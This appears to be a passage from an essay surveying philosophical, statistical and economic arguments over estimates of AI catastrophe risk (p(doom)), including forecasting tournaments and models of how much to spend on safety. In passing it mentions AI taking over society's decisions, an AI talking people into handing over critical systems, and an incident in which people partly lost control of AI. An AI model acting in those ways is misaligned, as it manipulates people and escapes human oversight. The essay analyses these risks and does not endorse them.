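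Davis illustrates the gap with two tasks that look alike. In the first, an experimenter shows photographs of Roman Catholic priests to people who don't know that all priests are men. There are about 400,000 priests, the photographs are a random sample, and every one shows a man. How probable is it that all priests are male? One reasonable model gives a 10% prior to "all male", another 10% to "all female", and spreads the remaining 80% evenly over the fractions in between. After k photographs of men, and ignoring a tiny correction, the probability that all priests are male is

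0.1(k + 1) / [0.1(k + 1) + 0.8]

After 11 photographs, the probability of "all male" is 1.2/2.0, or 60%. It is this high largely because 10% was set aside for "all male". With Laplace's even prior and nothing set aside, it would be only 0.25% even after 1,000 photographs.

In the second task the photographs show babies born in Brazil last year, and they are all boys. Now the right model treats each baby's sex as an independent coin toss. Eleven boys reveal nothing about the other five million or so babies, and the probability that all of them were boys remains absurdly small, about 1 in 2^5,000,000. (Long before it became appreciable, a sensible person would decide that the sample wasn't random.)

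Both models obey the axioms, and Davis thinks that a person who swapped them would be far more irrational than the people who make the famous logical slips in psychologists' experiments. We choose the right model for each case because we know something about churches and births. Researchers who find the same fault in 11 AI systems need similar knowledge of its causes. The 11 cases are good evidence about a future superintelligence if the fault comes from something common to all training, as the sex of priests comes from a rule of the Church, but they are hardly evidence at all if the fault has a separate cause in each system. The axioms don't determine which of these situations we are in, and much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics is about that question.

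A Bayesian can give some credence to each model and update those credences as data come in. Davis grants that this works for priests and babies, but he finds it unsatisfying, because the less people know, the more models they must include and the more arbitrary the weights become. For superintelligence, the data needed to choose between the models may also come too late.

Almost any behaviour can also be made to look coherent after the fact. Davis imagines a subject who gives "all priests are male" a probability of 10% before seeing any photographs, 90% after one and after two, and 10% again after three. These answers are coherent if the subject has suitable prior beliefs about how many photographs the experimenter would show if the statement were true and if it were false. But Davis chose those beliefs to fit the answers, so they don't explain them. He also doubts that people generally have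 a stable prior to discover. People will give a number when asked, but it may change with the way they are asked, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it changed how it asked about extinction by AI.

### Norton's case against a universal logic of induction

John Norton, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, sees a deeper problem than a lack of guidance. He argues in *Why Not Bayes* that no calculus, including probability, can serve as the logic of induction everywhere. To be useful, such a logic must count against some things that are logically possible, and whether those things happen is a matter of fact. The logic therefore works only where the facts are favourable. People used to hope that a single fact, the uniformity of nature, would justify induction everywhere, but every version they proposed was either false or too vague to have any content.

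Gelman and Shalizi make a similar point with an example from Norton. A chemist needs very few samples to establish the melting point of bismuth, because chemists know that samples of an element are physically alike. The inference depends on that fact and would fail for cheese, for example.

Norton uses the doomsday argument to show what happens when people calculate without such a fact. Suppose the world has lasted t years so far and will last T years in all. If the present is equally likely to be any of those T years, the probability that it is year t is 1/T. Assume also that all values of T are equally probable beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives, for any two lifespans T₁ and T₂ that are at least t,

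P(T₁ | t) / P(T₂ | t) = T₂ / T₁

If T₁ = t and T₂ = 10t, the world is ten times as likely to end now as at ten times its present age. Norton calls this an extraordinary conclusion to draw from the world's age alone, and he blames the use of probabilities that no fact supports. The arithmetic supports him, because a prior that favoured longer lifespans in proportion to their length would have made the ratio 1, and we know nothing about the world that would justify choosing one prior over the other.

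Norton accepts Bayesian analysis where the facts support it, and calls it a "wonderful instrument" in those cases. Physics supports a probability for an asteroid impact even if no such impact has ever happened. By the same standard, a p(doom) needs facts to support it. Davidson's prior is based on a short list of past technologies, and METR's trend is based on a set of measurements. Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that people could regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster is based mostly on judgement.

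Norton also argues that every proof that beliefs must be probabilities is circular, since the premises of a valid proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion. This objection seems too broad, because it applies equally to every proof in mathematics, and a proof is still useful when its premises are easier to accept than its conclusion. It would be better to ask whether these proofs meet that standard. The Dutch book argument assumes that for each bet a person has one price at which they would either buy or sell. People who hold a range of probabilities have a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling, so they can reject the argument at its first step.

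### Recht on forecasts of doom

Unlike Davis and Norton, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes directly about the danger of AI. In *The Doom Franchise*, a blog post for the graduate seminar on forecasting he taught in the autumn of 2026, Recht (2026) calls the Bay Area's AI pessimists a "millenarian death cult". He thinks scientific computing sets them apart from earlier prophets by giving their fears "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations".

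Recht's main precedent is World3, the computer simulation behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). He says it lent scientific rigour to Paul Ehrlich's prediction that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. This is a little unfair to World3, whose standard run put the collapse in the twenty-first century. His criticism fits the simulation behind *AI 2027* well, because its dates depended mainly on a guessed rate of acceleration, but it doesn't fit METR's time horizons, which are measurements.

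Recht's more original claim is that *AI 2027* is really a description of what AI companies are trying to build with trillions of dollars, not a forecast. He writes that it took its scenario from conversations with engineers and from speeches by executives and investors, and he calls such scenarios "design documents". His second post, *The Reverent in the Right* (Recht, 2026), published two days later, gives the automation of coding as an example. Predicting it was the scenario's great success, but Anthropic had already included it in its 2021 pitch to investors. Recht considers the scenario's other concrete predictions, such as a 30% rise in the stock market in 2026, a "mixed bag".

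This is partly right. When a company announces a plan and then carries it out, a forecaster who repeated the plan has shown less insight than one who worked out the result independently. The trends in computing also rest partly on decisions to keep spending, which people could change. But companies announce many plans that fail, and saying that this one would succeed by a certain date was still a forecast. Recht concedes that neither the critics he admires nor OpenAI's staff in 2016 expected automated coding to work so well. If the richest companies in the world are determined to build superintelligence, that is a reason to expect it sooner, but it isn't evidence about whether the result would be dangerous. Recht says that the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, by killing us or making us pets, but in September Anthropic's researchers mostly said that they feared this.

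Recht ended the course with his general objection to quantitative forecasting. His students had each chosen something to forecast, such as air quality or rain delays in cricket, and had to turn it into data and outcomes that a machine could grade. Recht (2026) argues in *Beyond the Forecast* that the important choices all come at this stage, and that afterwards "the game is more or less fixed". A forecaster judged on average performance has to use past frequencies, one judged by a scoring rule has to give probabilities, and in defensive forecasting the test even determines the method.

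Forecasters can also miss what matters by choosing the wrong question. Harford repeats a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures could have been accurate and still have misled the company, because the planners didn't ask whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

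The AI Impacts survey supports Recht's claim that framing the question fixes the answer, since asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the expected date of full automation by 69 years. But his claim is about problems with plenty of past data, and it doesn't hold when there is none. Carlsmith and Soares gave probabilities for the same six premises, and their estimates differed by a factor of 13. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts' and superforecasters' answers to the same question about extinction by AI differed by a factor of eight. The framing clearly had not fixed the answers, which suggests that they came mostly from the forecasters' background beliefs.

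### The defence of probabilities without models

Rationalists have been answering objections like these for years. Scott Alexander's *Probabilities Without Models*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, replied to readers who thought that nobody should state a probability without a well-defined model. Alexander answered that people have to act on such questions anyway, and that their actions will reflect some view of how likely things are. A person who refuses to put a number on AI catastrophe, and then does nothing about it, acts as if the probability were small.

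This is a strong reply to anyone who treats declining to state a probability as neutral, but it proves a bit less than it seems to, because a choice shows only whether someone is acting as if the probability is above or below a threshold. Suppose a government cares only about money, and can spend $1 billion on a precaution that would prevent a $100 billion disaster. If it pays, it is acting as if the chance of disaster is at least 1%, and if it doesn't, as if the chance is at most 1%. Neither choice commits it to a figure such as 5%. People who decline to state a number still act on opinions about the probability, but these may be only a loose set of upper and lower limits, some of which contradict each other.

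Gowers, for example, says he is far too uncertain to argue for any position on extinction by AI. Yet when he explains why the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has founded an institute for AI safety, he writes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. If he means a tenth of a percentage point, the calculation assumes nothing about the total risk except that it is at least 0.1%.

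Alexander returned to the subject on Astral Codex Ten in 2024 with *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, arguing that numbers are simply a convenient way to talk and that a probability was never supposed to show how much knowledge lies behind it. For example, 50% is a reasonable credence that a fair coin will land heads, and also that a bent coin will if we don't know which way it is bent. Seeing one toss would change our credence in the next for the bent coin but not for the fair one. The number is legitimate in both cases, but a listener needs more information to know how far to rely on it.

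Forecasters' results also support him. Superforecasters rarely have a statistical model of an election or a war, but their probabilities are still much better than chance. A rule against probabilities without models would have excluded a great deal of useful information. Such results can be used to tell a good forecaster from a bad one unless the outcomes are remote or unprecedented.

Bruno de Finetti offered a more radical defence. He held that every probability is personal, and his treatise opens by declaring that probability does not exist, meaning that it isn't a property of the world. The statistician David Spiegelhalter took up this claim in a 2024 essay for *Nature*. He asks people for the probability that a coin will land heads, then tosses it, looks at the result without showing them, and asks again. Most still answer 50%, although the result is no longer a matter of chance and Spiegelhalter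 knows it. He concludes that practically any probability, including one in a scientific paper or a weather forecast, is constructed from personal or collective judgement and often from doubtful assumptions, though it can be useful to act as if it were objective.

If that is right, critics can't dismiss p(doom) merely for being subjective, since a weather forecast is subjective in the same sense. Wright, who complains that the figures are hunches, must also show how they differ from respectable probabilities. Gelman and Shalizi never made that complaint. They agree that statisticians choose their models, priors and data by judgement, and they think this is no more subjective than the rest of science, because the choices then face tests they can fail. The weather forecaster, unlike the person with a p(doom), has been wrong thousands of times and has used those errors to improve. De Finetti's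 view permits someone to hold a credence of 10% in catastrophe, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt that credence.

Statisticians also disagree about the scope of their subject. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley like Recht, teaches forecasting as a practical skill. According to *Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course lecture notes*, forecasting uses statistics but is "much more far-reaching", and students should approach it like a sport, improving by making many forecasts. Gelman and Shalizi's paper doesn't rule this out. They reject the claim that Bayes' rule turns such judgements into rigorous induction, and a good forecaster doesn't need that claim.

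### Ngo's objection from inside the community

Some rationalists have dropped the claim as well. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published *Against strong Bayesianism* on LessWrong in 2020. He rejected the idea that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality which people should use to understand less capable reasoners such as themselves, though he did not object to Bayesian statistics. The ideal reasoner has unlimited computing power and starts with every hypothesis in mind. People have to invent their hypotheses, and usually find that the hardest part, so advice to imitate the ideal may not help them much. This is close to Gelman and Shalizi's complaint about the list.

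In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Ngo also objected that Bayesians assign credences to statements that are either true or false, although much of what people know consists of models and vague claims that are true to some degree. Statisticians face this problem daily, because a model that is certainly false in some details has zero probability of being true, however useful it may be.

The objection is weak against Hubinger's forecast of extinction, but it matters for broader definitions of catastrophe. During the Hugging Face attack, people lost control of AI to some extent and for some time. A forecaster who had given a 10% chance to "loss of control" in 2026 would need to say how much loss counts, and for how long, before anyone could judge whether the forecast was right.

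## Whether the estimates can guide decisions

The best-known case against using p(doom) in policy starts from the premise that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do, whereas a person can act on a credence without justifying it to anyone. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a restriction on the open release of AI models, which would burden people now to prevent a danger that may never come. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity, and they accept that companies may find them helpful.

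### Induction, deduction and judgement

A forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by subjective judgement backed by a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for extinction by AI.

Car insurers estimate risk by induction from similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, but that is accurate enough for their business. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or will lose control of it.

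Deduction can help estimate the risk of events that nobody has seen, such as very large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate how often larger ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

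Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. The forecasters included few quantitative models in their written reasons. They speculated, for example, that an AI might talk people into handing over critical systems, or might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

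Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does so except when it is below 1%, when they say 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first forecaster is 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

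These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions they get outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough for the logarithmic score, and only about 1,000 of those concern events with a true probability below 1%. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events, their own estimates imply only a 5% chance that none of them will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such errors "empirically undetectable". But their objection about reference classes still applies, because someone who is accurate about 300 other rare events might not be accurate about AI.

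### Uncertainty in both directions

A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer words such as "negligible". The manager gave the example of two people who put the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-assisted cyberattack cut off the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would go up to 10.2%. The two therefore expect different things well before any catastrophe.

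They also reveal a mistake. By the averaging rule, someone who gives the attack a 1% chance and would move to 1 in 1,000 if it happened should already be at 1 in 100,000 or higher, which is ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have found this mistake if the first person had only said "almost certainly not", so it gives the reply further support.

The reply also cites Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on February 11, 13 days before the invasion. Some commentators still ruled out an invasion that week. The forecast is good evidence that forecasts can be useful without a formal model, but wars have many precedents, and this question resolved within three months.

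A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a more damaging objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is low or that restricting AI would make things worse. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to reject such restrictions as "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a claim about the probability of catastrophe. They answer part of this in a footnote, placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule about who must justify a law, but it doesn't reduce the danger, and the people a company endangers haven't agreed to be put at risk.

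Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes use numbers for convenience too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times too high for them to call someone an optimist, which implies a limit of about 0.015%.

### How much precision a decision needs

An unreliable estimate may still be good enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. The economist Charles Jones models when this happens in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the $10 million at which US agencies typically value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head.

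Jones then allows for the possibility that money may not help much. In his baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, a year's entire GDP would remove half of that half, and the danger comes after ten years. As an approximation, a country should spend nothing if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

where willingness to pay is the value of the lives that spending could save, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. The table gives the best amount for different risks. The last row extends his equation to a risk he did not report.

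| Risk over the decade if nobody spends anything | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | about 40% |

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%. Precision matters a great deal near that threshold, since raising the estimate from 0.1% to 1% raises the best amount to spend from nothing to a sixth of GDP. Precision matters less well above it, where going from 1% to 10% multiplies the best amount by only 2.5. Someone who can't choose between 2% and 10% should still want to spend far more than anyone does now.

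The tournament's forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold. Spread evenly up to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade, and the experts' 3% is about 0.4%. Under the model, the best choice is to spend nothing in the first case and about 5% of GDP a year in the second, so the decision here depends on which forecast is right.

The estimate of effectiveness matters just as much, and it is a guess. If spending were a fifth as effective, the best amount would be zero even at a 1% risk. When Jones drew his inputs at random from wide ranges, the best amount was zero in a third of the simulations, though the average was 8.1% of GDP. A p(doom) doesn't measure how effective spending would be. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance that it kills everyone is about zero, but only because people would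 deflect it, so it would be foolish to cancel the deflection because the chance is low.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, because in them an enormous loss can justify almost any sacrifice, however unlikely the loss is. This is a fair criticism of arguments that count every person who might ever live. But Jones's baseline counts only people already alive, and it justifies no spending when the risk is very small. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies more spending, even without considering the far future.

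### The risk a planner would accept for faster growth

Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks what to spend on safety. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they first circulated in 2025, ask whether a benevolent planner should allow it at all. They write the probability of doom as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over society's main decisions. The term p₃ is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ is the chance that goals that start out right later go wrong and nobody can correct them.

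In the simplest version, a takeover either kills everyone at once, with probability p, or leads to growth of 30% a year for ever. Without a takeover, the economy grows at 1.75%. The planner values consumption C at

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

and discounts the future by 3% a year. If total welfare is W₀ without a takeover and W_A with a safe one, the planner is indifferent when W₀ = (1 − p)W_A. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

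p = 1 − W₀/W_A

The answer depends mainly on θ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, so explosive growth is worth a large risk of death. When θ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. In this model, people in rich countries are already close to that limit, so they have much less to gain from growth than to lose by dying.

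The thresholds also depend on an assumption that has received less attention. The formula measures C in multiples of a subsistence minimum, the level of consumption at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. The published thresholds imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean that someone spending $47,000 a year could subsist on about $1. The last column recalculates the thresholds for people who consume 100 times the minimum, which would be $470 for the same person.

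| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Highest acceptable risk at 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, and their main result is that the planner should accept a risk of no more than 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.) A more realistic minimum makes this limit 22 times higher. The limit is therefore about as uncertain as many of the estimates people might compare with it.

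Discounting also has the odd effect that the same planner would accept humanity's certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date carries about 0.28% of the total weight, so losing all of it for certain counts as much as a 0.28% risk of losing everything now.

The model leaves out the chance that AI will help people live longer. Jones also weighed growth against extinction in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

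These thresholds apply to the risk of doom if AI takes over, which can be far higher than a person's overall p(doom). To illustrate the superforecasters' 0.38%, Growiec and Prettner set p₁ at 20% and the other three probabilities at 10%. Someone with those beliefs thinks a takeover is unlikely, but gives it a 19% chance of ending in doom. That is well above both thresholds for a θ of 1.5, so even this person should oppose a takeover.

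Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and this conclusion is less sensitive to their assumptions than the threshold is. Even with a θ of 1, which makes the planner fairly tolerant of risk, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Assuming the higher minimum lowers this only to 77%.

### Eight million expected lives

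Gowers uses a much simpler calculation for his figure of over eight million expected lives. He multiplies 8.2 billion people by 0.1%, the reduction in risk that mathematicians might achieve. He supposes the 0.1% rather than estimating it.

If a 0.1% reduction in risk means a tenth of a percentage point, the starting risk matters only to whether mathematicians could achieve it. If it means a thousandth of whatever risk there is, the number of lives saved depends directly on the starting risk.

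| Starting risk | Share of it that mathematicians must remove to save 8.2 million | Expected lives saved by removing a thousandth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1/300 | 2.5 million |
| 5% | 1/50 | 410,000 |
| 0.38% | about 1/4 | 31,000 |
| 0.01% | impossible | 820 |

For someone whose starting figure could be anywhere from 0.01% to 30%, the second calculation gives anything from 820 to 2.5 million lives. Even so, a small institute might be worth funding across most of that range, because it costs little. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more good, but it would also cost far more, so the starting figure matters more for that decision.

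### Planning for several futures

Some critics would rather not ask for a probability at all. In *What makes a good prophecy?* (2024), Harford prefers two vivid, plausible but contradictory scenarios to a single forecast, because they shift people from asking what will happen to asking "what would we do if it did?" A government using this method could discover, for instance, that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre in an emergency. That would be worth knowing whether the chance of needing the authority is 1% or 20%.

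But somebody has to choose the two scenarios from countless others, and calling a scenario "plausible" is already a judgement of its likelihood. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn policymakers about the dangers of using fictional scenarios to predict what AI will do. One danger, according to the psychologist Steven Pinker, is that people may treat two scenarios as equally probable if they can imagine both equally well, so even people who refuse to state probabilities can still form them from the stories.

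Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. An example with invented figures shows what this standard for choosing policies assumes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Better network security costs 1 unit, brings 2 units of everyday benefits and removes a tenth of the risk. A pause in AI development costs 50 units and removes four fifths of the risk. The government can choose only one, and the table shows the expected cost of each choice.

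| Choice | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 100 | 400 |
| Better security | −0.1 | 89 | 359 |
| Pause | 50.2 | 70 | 130 |

Better security beats doing nothing in every column, so it passes the test. The pause fails because it would be a waste if there were no risk. But the pause is the best choice whenever the risk is above about 7%, so a government that follows the test is acting as if the risk is lower than that. The reader who complained that uncertainty applies in both directions made this point too, asking whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

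Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best option for the true risk. If the risk lies between 0.1% and 10%, the worst-case regret is 19 for security and about 50 for the pause, so the rule selects security. If the range extends to 40%, the worst-case regret for security rises to 229 and the rule selects the pause. The rule needs no single probability, but the decision depends on where the range ends.

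Benthall writes risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. This suggests that policies that reduce vulnerability could work under many estimates, since measures like backup power and secure networks protect people against several hazards. But the three terms multiply, so the amount worth spending on such policies still depends on how likely the hazards are.

Governments could also respond to the smaller losses of life and money that AIRO forecasts. Harford values these forecasts because people can observe the losses. Responding to them helps prevent a catastrophe only if smaller harms come first. Suppose a government waits to act until an AI accident kills 100 people, and such an accident would happen in time in 70% of the cases that end in catastrophe. If the total risk is 10%, the policy does nothing about 3 percentage points of it.
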